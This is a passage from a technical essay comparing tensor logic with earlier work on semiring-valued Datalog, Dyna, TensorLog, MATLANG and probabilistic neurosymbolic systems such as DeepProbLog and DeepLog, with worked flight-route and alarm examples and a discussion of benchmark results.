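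That trick works because maximum and multiplication also form a semiring, as long as no entry is negative. Averaging and multiplication don't, because the result of averaging depends on how the terms are grouped. Averaging 1 and 2, then averaging the result with 6, gives 3.75, but averaging 2 and 6 first, then averaging the result with 1, gives 2.5. A compiler can therefore regroup the terms of a program that uses `max=` on non-negative entries, but not those of one that uses `avg=`. The semiring laws make this difference easy to see, while in tensor logic the two look like interchangeable options.

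### Relations whose rows carry values

The general theory comes from *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007), which defines a K-relation as a function that gives every possible tuple a value from a semiring K, with only finitely many values other than 0. If K is true/false, this is an ordinary relation. If K is the natural numbers, it is a table that can have duplicate rows. If K is the real numbers, it is a sparse tensor, as Abo Khamis and colleagues point out.

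In a database, a union adds the values of matching tuples and a join multiplies them. A projection adds the values of all the tuples that become identical when it drops an argument. Before 2007, researchers had separate methods for handling tables with duplicates, incomplete data, probabilistic data and lineage (tracking which input rows an answer came from). Green and colleagues showed that all four were cases of this calculation.

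One of their examples is practically the two-leg rule:

```
Q(x, y) :- R(x, z), R(z, y)
```

They give R(a, a) the value 2, R(a, b) the value 3 and R(b, b) the value 4. Q(a, b) is then 2·3 + 3·4 = 18, Q(a, a) is 4 and Q(b, b) is 16. These are the nonzero entries of the matrix R multiplied by itself. Domingos's definitions of tensor join and tensor projection are the 2007 definitions of join and projection, with the real numbers as K and indices in place of attributes.

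The 2007 paper also explains why the common structure should be a semiring. Database systems rearrange queries to run them faster, for example by changing the order of joins or by joining before taking a union. Green and colleagues proved that a standard list of these rearrangements is valid if and only if K is a commutative semiring. Any new kind of value must therefore satisfy the laws above if rules evaluated over it are to be rearranged in the same ways.

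#### Keeping the calculation and changing the values

Green and colleagues also keep a record of how each answer arose. Label the flight from A to B p, the one from B to D r, the one from A to C q and the one from C to D s. The two-leg query then gives (A, D) the value

```
p·r + q·s
```

This polynomial records that there are two derivations and which flights each one uses. Substituting the fares gives 7 in the cheapest-cost semiring, and substituting 1 for every flight gives 2 in the counting semiring. Substituting the strengths from the earlier training example, 0.9 and 0.5 through B and 0.2 and 0.5 through C, gives 0.55 over the real numbers. Green and colleagues proved that for any query without recursion or negation, a system can compute the polynomials once and evaluate them later in any commutative semiring.

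A related theorem shows when a program can convert one kind of value to another partway through. Converting before or after a query gives the same result for every query exactly when the conversion is a homomorphism, meaning that it preserves 0, 1, addition and multiplication. The step function is a homomorphism on numbers that are zero or positive, so a program without recursion can carry counts through all its rules and apply the step function once at the end.

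Negative numbers break the property because they can cancel positive ones, as in the one-unit neural network. A cut-off at one half, a seemingly natural choice for learned weights, fails even on positive numbers. It maps 0.7 and 0.6 to true, so a rule that needs both should succeed, but it maps their product, 0.42, to false. Thresholding a trained program's weights can therefore give a different answer from thresholding its final result.

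#### Where the analogy stops

Some familiar laws of logic don't carry over to every semiring. In Datalog, repeating a condition changes nothing, so these two rules are equivalent:

```
Direct(x, y) ← Flight(x, y)
Direct(x, y) ← Flight(x, y), Flight(x, y)
```

Over the real numbers, a flight of strength 0.9 gets the value 0.9 from the first and 0.81 from the second. The union of a relation with itself also doubles every value. Green and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions, which already apply to tables with duplicates. The exceptions matter for the claim that rules and tensor equations share a semantics, because two logically equivalent programs can give different results over the real numbers and so can behave differently in training.

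Probabilities also require a careful choice of semiring. If the strengths above are independent probabilities that each flight runs, the route through B works with probability 0.45 and the one through C with probability 0.1. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.505, while ordinary addition gives 0.55. Green and colleagues adopt a solution from earlier database research. They give each tuple an event, meaning a set of possible outcomes, compute with unions and intersections of events, and calculate a probability only at the end.

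Missing data cause a subtler problem. Suppose a query adds up the landing fees of every city with a direct flight from A. There are direct flights to B, where the fee is 10, and C, where it is 20, but not to D, where the fee is unknown. The answer should be 30. The usual method multiplies each fee by 1 if there is a flight and by 0 if there isn't, then adds the results. But if any calculation with an unknown value has an unknown result, then 0 times D's fee is unknown, and so is the total.

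Abo Khamis and colleagues want an order on the values with "unknown" at the bottom, because their account of recursion needs a starting point. They prove that no extension of the real numbers with such an order can keep the law a · 0 = 0. They therefore give up that law and keep the multiplication separate from the condition that a flight exists. Tensor logic's default of 0 would give the right total here, but it would give 10 if the missing fee were C's.

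### Programs built on the same idea

The closest ancestor of tensor logic as a programming language is Dyna, which Eisner and Filardo (2011) describe in *Dyna* as an extension of Datalog for modern AI. They complained, much as Domingos does, that AI systems had become so large that they were hard to build and change. In *Treating Machine Learning Algorithms As Declaratively Specified Circuits*, they write that an experiment an advisor casually suggests may take six months to implement. They wanted programmers to write only the equations and leave storage and execution to a compiler.

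An ordinary Datalog program proves that a statement is true, while a Dyna program also calculates a value for it. In Dyna the weighted two-leg rule is:

```
twoleg(X, Z) += flight(X, Y) * flight(Y, Z).
```

The `+=` sums over every variable that is in the body but not in the head, here Y. Tensor logic uses the same convention, and the rule means the same as `S[x, z] = P[x, y] P[y, z]`. Dyna programmers choose the operation that combines the terms. To find the cheapest fare, they would add the two fares in each term and take the minimum of the results. Eisner and Filardo state that ordinary Datalog is the special case in which every provable statement has the value "true", the comma means "and", and the rule combines its derivations with "or".

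Dyna is broader than tensor logic in some ways. Its rules can build lists and other nested terms, which makes Dyna as powerful as a general-purpose language but also means that its programs may never stop. Tensor logic covers Datalog without such functions, and Domingos writes that supporting them would require unification, the matching procedure that Prolog uses for nested terms. Dyna also distinguishes a statement with no value from one with value 0. In Eisner and Filardo's example, the "sibling" value of two people who share no parent is null, and a programmer who wants 0 has to add a rule for it.

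The overlap extends to neural networks and learning. Eisner and Filardo list recurrent neural networks, message passing and iterative optimisation among Dyna's core uses, and say that Dyna programs support automatic differentiation. They also accept that some programs will have several solutions or none. They established that one equation-based extension of Datalog could describe a wide range of AI algorithms concisely, but left open how to run them all efficiently, which they call "a substantial general program of research".

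TensorLog, which William Cohen introduced in 2016, concentrates on learning. It stores each two-argument relation as a sparse matrix and compiles logical queries into chains of matrix operations. To find the two-leg trips from A, it starts with a vector that has a 1 for A and 0 for every other city:

```
(1, 0, 0, 0) × Flight = (0, 1, 1, 0)
(0, 1, 1, 0) × Flight = (0, 0, 0, 2)
```

The entry for D is again 2. With the strengths from the training example, the same two multiplications give (0, 0.9, 0.2, 0) and then 0.55 for D. Because every step is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the weights of facts and rules using examples of correct answers. TensorLog showed, nine years before tensor logic, that a neural network library could run and train a class of logic programs as matrix products. These programs can only use relations with one or two arguments and recursion to a fixed depth.

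Taisuke Sato's *A Linear Algebraic Approach to Datalog Evaluation* (2017) uses matrices for exact logical inference, with no learning. His method replaces repeated rule application with an equation to solve. If F is the flight matrix, the reachability program corresponds to finding a matrix Y for which

```
Y = ε (F + F Y)
```

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the entries finite even when there are loops. With ε = 0.1, each direct flight gets the value 0.1, and the trip from A to D gets 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Changing every positive entry to 1 produces the same five facts that forward chaining finds. Sato proved that this kind of conversion recovers exactly what the program implies, for Datalog programs that use two-argument relations and whose rules each contain at most one recursive condition. The numbers in between have no logical meaning of their own. They only need to be positive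 in the right places.

### What matrix algebra can and cannot express

These systems show that many rules translate into matrix operations, but not which ones do. Database theorists answered that with MATLANG, a small matrix language designed for proving theorems. It includes matrix multiplication, addition, transposition (swapping rows and columns) and a few other standard operations. They compared it with a logical language, positive relational algebra, which covers joins, projections, unions and selections of matching values but has no negation.

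In *On matrices and K-relations*, Brijder, Gyssens and Van den Bussche (2019) observe that a K-relation with r arguments is essentially a tensor with r dimensions, and conclude that the algebra of K-relations can serve as a full query language for tensors. They prove that, over a commutative semiring, MATLANG expresses the same matrix queries as positive relational algebra limited to intermediate results with at most three arguments. The two-leg query meets this limit because its join has three arguments, x, y and z.

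A query that looks for four cities with direct flights between every pair has to keep track of four cities at once, and MATLANG can't express it. Geerts, Riveros and colleagues (2020), in *Expressive power of linear algebra query languages*, removed this limit by adding a sum that runs over all the positions in a matrix. The four-city query then takes four nested sums, one for each city. They call the extended language sum-MATLANG and prove the following:

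Over any commutative semiring, sum-MATLANG and positive relational algebra can express exactly the same queries when the input relations and the result have at most two arguments.

Intermediate results can have any number of arguments, but the theorem restricts inputs and results because a matrix has only two indices. It therefore doesn't cover a relation between an origin, a destination and an airline, though the theory of K-relations does, since its definitions work for any number of arguments.

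The theorem is stronger than a translation of rules into einsums because it goes in both directions. Any expression in one language has an equivalent in the other, for every commutative semiring at once. But the theorem leaves out two things that tensor logic needs. The first is the nonlinearity in a neural network. Over the real numbers, positive relational algebra can only compute polynomials of its inputs, and a sigmoid isn't a polynomial, so the equivalence covers the weighted sums in a layer but not the function applied to them.

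It also leaves out recursion. Sum-MATLANG can't compute which cities are connected by a route of any length, so the Reach program has no equivalent in it. Geerts and colleagues show that this becomes possible with loops that multiply matrices and a step function. If I is the matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the expression for four cities is

```
step((I + F)⁴)
```

For the trip from A to D, the entry in the power is 12, which the step function turns into a 1. The result also marks every city as reachable from itself, which the Datalog program does not. With unrestricted loops, the language can express most of linear algebra, including determinants and matrix inverses, but it can then do far more than a single Datalog rule.

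### The dispute over novelty

This literature is the background to the anonymous journal review that rated tensor logic "Bad". The reviewer said that the paper was not original, that its bibliography was inadequate, and that revision could not fix the lack of novelty. The reviewer objected that Dyna, work on Datalog over semirings, and existing methods for running logic programs as einsums on graphics processors already covered everything in the paper.

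The reviewer said that a proper account of the earlier work would amount to a survey of the field, and attached a list that an AI system had compiled. It has about two dozen entries, each with a sentence or two on what the work supposedly anticipated. An AI-written list is a reasonable place to start, but the works themselves have to support the charge, and the list contains mistakes:

- It says TensorLog has the same name as tensor logic. The names are similar, but they are not the same.
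- It credits *Provenance Semirings* with extending Datalog without negation to any commutative semiring. For recursive programs, Green and colleagues require more, because a fact can have infinitely many derivations and the semiring must be able to add them all up. The natural numbers don't qualify until infinity joins them.
- It describes the work by Geerts and colleagues as a result about "linear/tensor algebra", although their theorem is about matrices and relations with at most two arguments.
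- Against Domingos's claim that tensor decomposition generalises predicate invention, it cites a system that learns Datalog programs by gradient descent. That is related work on learning rules, but by the list's own description it doesn't decompose tensors.

These mistakes do not make the two identities new. The 2007 definitions contain the join and the projection, Eisner and Filardo's paper has the summing rule, and Brijder and colleagues state the connection between relations and tensors directly. By the time of Krötzsch's *Modern Datalog*, a tutorial on the language, semiring generalisations were a standard extension.

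The criticism of the bibliography is also correct. The manuscript that Domingos submitted in 2026 doesn't cite *Provenance Semirings*, Dyna, TensorLog, Sato or the MATLANG papers. It introduces tensor join and tensor projection as definitions that the correspondence leads to, so a reader new to the subject would probably think he came up with them. The reviewer also accused Domingos of ignoring earlier work on purpose. A list of earlier papers can't show that he did so deliberately, and the only support in the review is Domingos's publication record.

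The review makes a much stronger case against the novelty of the foundation than against the novelty of what Domingos builds on it. His most distinctive proposal is to carry out rules on embeddings, with a setting that controls how far similar objects share conclusions. The parts of this proposal have precedents. Domingos cites Paul Smolensky's 1990 method for representing structures as products of vectors, and the review cites neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017 and which match symbols by the similarity of their vectors. But the review doesn't identify an earlier system with the same combination.

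### Whether an old foundation can support a useful new language

The best defence of tensor logic is that it could be useful even though every identity behind it is old. Domingos argues for a new language because each existing one solves only part of the problem, a point he repeated in his April 2026 talk. K-relations are a mathematical definition, MATLANG is a tool for studying expressiveness, and TensorLog handles a restricted set of programs. Someone who wants to derive a graph from rules, run a neural network on it and train the result needs software that does all three. Tensor logic would meet that need if it did them all in one readable notation.

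Dyna is the difficult case for this defence, since it had nearly the same aim and could already express neural networks, rules and gradients. Its history also suggests that a good notation isn't enough. In a Hacker News discussion, the developer of Dyna3, a recent version, described it as a research project that would need several more person-years of work to mature. However, Dyna has had some influence through other languages, such as Logica, an open-source Datalog variant for data science that inherits some of Dyna's notation for combining values.

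Tensor logic's narrower design could be an advantage here. A Dyna compiler has to find an efficient way to run almost any system of equations, while a tensor logic compiler mostly has to run sums of products followed by simple functions, which graphics processors already do well when the tensors are dense. Domingos's plan for adoption is also more practical than a fresh start. He wants programmers to begin by using tensor logic inside Python as a neater einsum with reasoning added, and expects it to gradually take over the functions of NumPy and PyTorch.

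The semiring literature would help with that plan. If tensor logic let programmers declare a semiring, it would find cheapest routes without exponentials and use the right default for missing entries. It could also warn them when an operation such as `avg=` makes regrouping unsafe. Someone could then test whether the language is worth having by writing the same rule-based graph network in tensor logic, in Dyna, and in PyTorch with a Datalog engine, and comparing how long each version takes to write and how many mistakes it contains.

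## Unification by weighing the possible worlds of a logical formula

Probabilities fit the semiring view awkwardly. With one set of flight strengths, ordinary addition gave 0.55 for the trip from A to D, but the correct probability was 0.505. The definition by De Smet and De Raedt, which multiplies a logical value by a degree of belief, avoids this error because it counts each possible state of the facts exactly once.

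### A logical value times a belief

Take the formula φ, "there is a two-leg trip from A to D". An interpretation ω, or possible world, gives every symbol a value. In one world, for example, the flights from A to B and from B to D run and the other two don't. The logic function l(φ, ω) is the value of the formula in that world, which in Boolean logic is 1 or 0. The belief function b(φ, ω) is the weight of the world, and θ stands for the parameters of the network that produces it. Inference means computing

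```
F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b_θ(φ, ω) dm(ω)
```

The m is a measure, which determines how much each set of worlds counts. The definition needs an integral because some symbols have infinitely many possible values, such as a delay in minutes. If there are finitely many worlds and each counts once, the integral is a sum:

```
F(φ) = Σ_ω l(φ, ω) · b_θ(φ, ω)
```

With true/false logic, this sum is called weighted model counting. It adds up the weights of all truth assignments that satisfy the formula. Logicians call such an assignment a model, a term unrelated to trained models. If the weights are the probabilities of the worlds, the sum is the probability that the formula is true.

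The underlying idea is that a probabilistic model can consist of independent random choices and a deterministic system that works out their consequences. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) traces this idea to Laplace in 1814. Taisuke Sato based a semantics for logic programs on it in 1995.

DeepProbLog applies the same principle to neural networks. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, illustrate it with an alarm that should go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake:

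```
nn(classifier1, Video)   :: burglary(Video).
nn(classifier2, Seismic) :: earthquake(Seismic).
alarm(Video, Seismic) :- burglary(Video).
alarm(Video, Seismic) :- earthquake(Seismic).
```

The first two lines take the probability of a burglary from a network that processes video, and the probability of an earthquake from one that processes sensor data. Suppose the networks output 0.7 and 0.01. There are four worlds:

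| Burglary | Earthquake | Weight | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 | 1 |
| no | no | 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297 | 0 |

The first three weights add up to 0.703, the probability that the alarm should go off. Both networks can learn from examples labelled only "alarm" or "no alarm". The slope of the alarm probability is 0.99 with respect to the burglary probability and 0.3 with respect to the earthquake probability, so training on a missed alarm mostly corrects the burglary network.

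Systems that fit this definition include DeepProbLog, NeurASP, Scallop and TensorLog, but De Smet and De Raedt argue the case in detail for only seven of the 26 they list. The definition fits probabilistic systems more naturally than fuzzy ones such as Logic Tensor Networks, which evaluate a formula at a single set of truth values. To include fuzzy systems, the definition puts all the belief on one interpretation, so the integral no longer sums over several. Some other systems on the list use a neural network to compute the truth values themselves, and De Smet and De Raedt concede that it is debatable whether these are symbolic. The definition also needs an extension to cover the common task of finding the single most likely world, which requires a maximum instead of a sum.

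### Why the einsum gives a different answer

Suppose each of the four flights runs with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The einsum for the two-leg trip from A to D gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Weighted model counting goes through 16 equally likely worlds:

| Open routes | Number of worlds | Amount the einsum adds |
|---|---|---|
| only via B | 3 | 3 |
| only via C | 3 | 3 |
| both | 1 | 2 |
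| neither | 9 | 0 |

The trip is possible in 7 of the 16 worlds, so its probability is 0.4375. The einsum gives 8 out of 16 because it counts twice the world in which both routes are open. The result is the average number of open routes, not a probability. If each flight ran with probability 0.9, the einsum would give 1.62, while the probability of a trip would be about 0.96.

The step function has to come before the average. If a program counts the open routes in each world, applies the step function to each count and then takes the average, the result is 7/16. Applying the step function at the end would turn 0.5 into 1.

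The einsum gave the right answer for fog and late flights because exactly one of "fog" and "no fog" is true, whereas several stopovers can be available at once.

A simpler repair is to subtract the overlap, using x + y − xy in place of x + y. That gives the correct answer here, 0.4375, but only because the two routes have no flight in common. If we add a flight from D to E, also with probability 0.5, each of the two three-leg routes from A to E is open with probability 1/8, and the formula gives 15/64. The correct answer is 14/64, because both routes depend on the same last flight.

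### Compiling the formula into a circuit

The number of worlds doubles with every flight, so a program can't list them all for a realistic timetable. DeepProbLog instead compiles the formula into a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. The compiler first rewrites the formula so that the alternatives exclude each other:

```
(AB and BD)  or  (AC and CD)
(AB and BD)  or  (not (AB and BD)  and  AC and CD)
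```

Here AB means that the flight from A to B runs. The two lines are logically equivalent, but the second counts the route via C only when the route via B is closed. Adding and multiplying now gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375. For the alarm, the same rewriting gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703.

This works because the rewritten formula has two properties. The two sides of an "or" can never both be true, so their probabilities add. The parts of an "and" share no facts, so their probabilities multiply if the facts are independent. The negated part needs both properties too, so it becomes "either AB is cancelled, or AB runs and BD is cancelled", which has probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

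The earlier theorem about homomorphisms explains why the formula needs rewriting. Replacing true with 1 and false with 0 preserves "and" but not "or", because "true or true" is true while 1 + 1 is 2. This problem doesn't arise if the two sides of the "or" are never both true.

The finished circuit is a sum-product computation like those in the previous sections, and gradient descent can train through it. Its slopes also differ from the einsum's. For the flight from A to B, the einsum's slope is 0.5, the probability that the connecting flight runs. The circuit's slope is 0.375, because the flight only makes a difference if the connection runs and the route via C is closed. The drawback is that a circuit can be exponentially larger than its formula, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*.

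### The DeepLog machine

The 2025 definition treats the logic and belief functions as black boxes, so computing it directly requires going through every possible world. Derkinderen and colleagues built DeepLog to make this computation practical. DeepLog has an intermediate language that other neurosymbolic languages can be translated into, and a layer of circuits that run on graphics processors.

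Every part of a DeepLog formula has a tag for the kind of value it takes, such as Boolean, probabilistic or fuzzy, and the programmer specifies how to convert one kind into another. In the alarm example, the "or" is Boolean and the weights are probabilities. Changing the tag on the "or" to a fuzzy logic turns DeepProbLog's computation into that of a different family of systems. Logic and belief are therefore both cases of what the paper calls a labelling function, rather than two fixed parts, and a formula can combine and nest any number of these functions.

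Because so little changes between systems, DeepLog allows cleaner comparisons than usual. One experiment asks for the sum of two numbers made up of handwritten digits, when the training labels give only the sum:

| Method | One-digit numbers | Four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic as a layer of the system | 97.9% | 91.8% |
| The same logic only in the loss | 97.3% | 0.04% |
| Neural network alone | 97.5% | 0% |

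The gap is large, but the task favours the first method. The logic layer already contains the rules of addition, so the network only has to recognise digits. In the other two cases the network also has to do the addition, even if the loss penalises wrong sums during training. The result is good evidence for keeping known rules in the running system, but we can infer little from it about problems where nobody knows the rules.

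DeepLog doesn't replace the languages people write programs in. It works on formulas without variables, so a translator first has to replace the variables with specific objects. Naive substitution for the sum of two digits produces 1,900 copies of one rule, but a translator that starts from the question "is the sum 4?" needs only five. The circuits contain no loops, so recursive rules have to be unrolled beforehand. DeepLog also can't yet determine automatically which rewriting makes a given formula efficient.

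### Possible worlds as a tensor

Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues (2026), in *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, express the same kind of count with tensors. They represent a formula as a tensor with one index for each basic statement, where each index is 0 for false or 1 for true. The two-leg formula has four basic statements, one for each flight, so its tensor T has 16 cells, seven of which contain a 1. If P1 to P4 hold the probabilities that each flight is cancelled or runs, the probability of the trip is

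```
p = T[a, b, c, d] P1[a] P2[b] P3[c] P4[d]
```

This is an einsum that a programmer could write in tensor logic. It gives 7/16 because its indices range over whether each flight runs, whereas the einsum that gave 0.5 had an index over cities. Domingos's single operation is therefore enough to compute the right probability. But the two-leg rule doesn't translate directly into this einsum, so someone has to construct T.

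Logical deduction can be done with a similar calculation. A set of rules entails a conclusion if there is no world in which the rules are true and the conclusion is false. To check this, a program multiplies the tensor for the rules by the tensor for the conclusion's negation and sums over all the indices. The rules entail the conclusion exactly when the total is 0.

Negation takes extra work because 1 − x is not a product. Goessmann and colleagues represent false as the vector (1, 0) and true as (0, 1), so that "not" is a matrix that swaps the two entries.

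The main example is a 4 by 4 Sudoku. Each of the 16 cells can contain any of four digits, which makes 64 basic statements, so a single tensor for the puzzle would have 2⁶⁴ entries. A network of small matrices replaces that tensor, with one group for each of the 64 constraints. The constraint propagation algorithm passes messages between neighbouring matrices about which values are still possible. It is sound, meaning it never rules out a value that a solution needs. It is incomplete because some conclusions follow only from many constraints taken together, but it solves the puzzle in the paper.

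The formalism can also mix strict and flexible rules. In an accounting example, every invoice must go to exactly one of two accounts, and invoices with a certain feature usually go to the first account. The strict rule gives a weight of zero to every world that violates it, while the flexible rule only changes the weights.

The unification is narrower than the title suggests. The logic is propositional, so it has no variables that range over objects, and the two-leg rule needs a separate formula for every pair of cities. The account of neural networks covers functions between finite sets, and adjustable weights have to be rounded to a finite list of values, which leaves out most of what makes networks trainable by gradient descent.

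### What the separation preserves

In tensor logic, one real-valued tensor can act as a relation, a table of weights or both. De Smet and De Raedt keep the two roles separate, which makes some guarantees possible. For example, a world without an open route contributes nothing to the probability of a trip, whatever the network outputs. Training can make the probabilities wrong, but it can't change which conclusions follow from which premises. Marra and colleagues give an example of how a neural network can get probabilistic reasoning wrong. If two independent events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the probability of both is 0.14, but a generic network given those two numbers need not multiply them.

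The drawback is that the network remains a black box. The definition works just as well with probabilities entered by hand, and De Smet and De Raedt point out that it then describes the older field of statistical relational AI. Tensor logic covers more because it expresses the inside of a transformer in the same notation as the rules. It also includes a way to train the result, while De Smet and De Raedt define only inference.

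### The dispute over independence

DeepProbLog multiplies separate probabilities to get the weight of a world, as in the alarm table. This treats the networks' outputs as independent once the input is known. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that this assumption makes networks overconfident and harder to train.

Their example is a traffic light on which red and green must not be lit together. If the network's probabilities for the two lamps are r and g, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg, which is 1 only if r or g is 0. Suppose the image is too dark to show which of the two lamps is lit. A sensible output would give "only red" and "only green" a probability of 0.5 each, but no choice of r and g produces this. Setting both to 0.5 gives the forbidden case a probability of 0.25. Training on the rule alone therefore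 pushes the network to rule out one of the lamps, even when the image doesn't justify it.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reply that the problem comes from training only on examples that obey the rule. They represented each lamp with a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. When the training examples included pairs that broke the rule as well as pairs that obeyed it, two independent networks learned to identify the state of both lamps almost perfectly. They predicted that both lamps were off for every input when the violations were left out. A single network that assigned probabilities to all four combinations, and so didn't assume independence, did worse than the independent pair, predicting the same permitted combination for every permitted input.

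This is a convincing answer to the claim that independence ruins training, at least on a small task. It doesn't address uncertainty, because the digits are legible and the network never needs to express doubt. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) covers a harder case, where the labels show only whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets all of these labels right, so having examples with both labels doesn't rule that reading out. Ideally the system would divide its belief between the two readings. Independent outputs of 0.5 can't do that, because they give a probability of only 0.5 that the digits differ, even for a pair labeled as different. The network has to commit to one reading, which may be wrong. The paper proves that independent models can express this kind of doubt only in extremely rare cases.

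Marra and colleagues reply instead that independence is "a modelling choice". The definition allows any belief function, and systems descended from Markov logic assign weights directly to whole worlds. Even in DeepProbLog, rules can make facts depend on each other. For the dark traffic light, a programmer can add one random fact, "red phase", with probability 0.5, and two rules that light the red lamp if it is true and the green lamp if it is false. This gives exactly the half-and-half answer that independent r and g could not.

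So the objection applies to a common default, not to the whole approach, and Marra and colleagues accept that the results hold wherever a system uses that default. The default is common because independent weights help make the circuits efficient. A programmer who departs from it also has to anticipate the dependence. For the binary digits, that would mean writing a rule, before training, for the possibility that the network has swapped 0 and 1.

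## The case for keeping neural and symbolic systems separate

DeepProbLog and similar systems train neural networks through a logic program, so the networks and the logic have to share enough mathematics for gradients to pass between them. A general neural model can instead write a program or a proof as text for a separate symbolic tool to run or check. Researchers may not need to build symbolic structure into large networks, because there is evidence that it develops during ordinary training.

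### Text as the only connection

In the departures board example, a large pretrained model can read a photograph of the board and write the four Datalog facts, and an ordinary Datalog engine, which needs no gradients, can apply the two-leg rule. The model may still misread a city, which was part of Domingos's complaint about hybrids, but a person can find the mistake by comparing the short list of facts with the board. The programmer can also switch to a better model without retraining anything.

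Mathematics has the strictest version of this arrangement. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez gives the example of a language model whose outputs a proof assistant checks, and cites the work behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems. AlphaProof's network proposes a proof step in the formal language of Lean, the proof checker that Yang and Shan used. Lean rejects the step if it is invalid, and otherwise computes what remains to be proved. The neural and symbolic parts interact only by exchanging text. Lean provides no gradients, but its verdicts can still train the network, because reinforcement learning requires only a record of which attempts succeeded.

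When Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, so nobody has to read the proof, however unreliable the neural network that wrote it. This guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can change the problem.

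The main disadvantage is that a rejection contains little information. In the burglary example, the gradient showed how much each of the two networks should change after a missed alarm. A checker that only accepts or rejects can't do that, so the network has to learn from many attempts.

### Joint training on five benchmarks

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) make a detailed experimental case for the division of labour. They compare two ways to supply symbols to a human-written program. In what they call neurosymbolic training, a small network learns to recognise the symbols from labels that give only the final answer. In neurosymbolic prompting, a foundation model (a large model pretrained on general data) names the symbols from a prompt with a few examples, without further training.

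The trained systems were Scallop and ISED. The prompted models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models. These are the best results of each kind:

| Benchmark | Task | Trained | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | add five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| HWF5 | evaluate a handwritten expression with three digits | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| CLUTRR | work out how two people in a text are related | 40.0% | 79.0% |
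| CLEVR | answer questions about an image of simple objects | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Leaf | identify a plant from a photograph of a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% |

Training won on three of the five benchmarks, so the table alone doesn't support the case for prompting. Stein and colleagues rely instead on the trend with model size. Their first objection, which they call the compute pitfall, is that training a specialised network helps less as general models grow. In the Qwen family, accuracy on Sum5 rose from 7.5% with 3 billion parameters to 59.5% with 7 billion and 79.0% with 72 billion.

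Larger models generally did better, but not always. The largest InternVL model got none of the handwritten expressions right, while a model half its size got 14%, and the larger of two Llama models was worse at identifying leaves. All of these models are now old, and I expect current ones to read digits much better. The word "compute" is a little misleading, because prompting saves the user from training a model, but running one with 72 billion parameters to read a digit still takes a lot of compute. Stein and colleagues accept that small specialised models may be necessary when resources are limited.

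Their second objection, the data pitfall, is that a specialised network learns the peculiarities of its dataset. When they added 3% random noise to the images, the trained system lost 21 percentage points on the handwritten expressions and 11 on the leaves, while the prompted model lost 6 on each.

One example from Sum5 ends in a digit that looks like a 1 but is labelled 2. Gemini read it as a 1, while Scallop's network read it as a 2 and so got the right sum. Stein and colleagues suspect this is due to memorisation. The network may also have learned how people in this dataset write a 2, which is useful as long as new images come from the same source. The effect of noise is harder to justify, because the noise was too faint to make the images hard to read.

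The program pitfall matters most for the guarantees of logic. Joint training rewards the network for any symbols from which the program derives the right answer, even if the symbols are wrong. Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination. It includes reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program is faulty and only false symbols lead to the right answer. In one CLUTRR story, Gemini extracted the correct facts, but the rules were too weak to derive the answer from them. Scallop's network falsely output that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program derived the right answer from that.

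To measure the problem, researchers checked Scallop's intermediate symbols on the questions that Scallop got right and prompted Gemini got wrong. The symbols were correct in 14% of these cases on CLEVR and in none on CLUTRR. The leaf dataset has no labels for intermediate features, so the researchers asked ten people about 45 of Scallop's descriptions. The respondents rejected 59% of the descriptions of leaf margins, 60% of those of shape and 47% of those of texture. They hardly agreed about texture, so people may not be able to judge it from a photograph.

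These examples show that a right answer with a valid derivation can rest on false facts produced by the network. The percentages don't measure how often Scallop's symbols are wrong in general, because the sample contains only questions on which the other system failed, and mistakes that still lead to the right answer are likely to be common there. On Sum5, for instance, a network could hardly reach 97.5% without reading nearly all the digits correctly.

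Stein and colleagues object to training a network through a symbolic program, but they still want a program in the system. On the CLUTRR benchmark, Gemini with a program stayed accurate as questions required more reasoning steps, while Gemini reasoning in words fell behind.

In 2025, the approach's weak point was that a person had to choose the symbols and write the program. Stein and colleagues considered this the main unsolved problem, and gave an example in which ChatGPT wrote incorrect code for a CLEVR question. Models have since become much better at doing this work themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) covers a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In a setup called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a navigation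 program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened.

Here the neural model chose the symbols and wrote the rules, and a conventional computer ran them. ARC Prize cautions that such results reflect the model and its tools together. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, so they are easier to capture in a program than most real situations.

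### Symbolic structure inside trained networks

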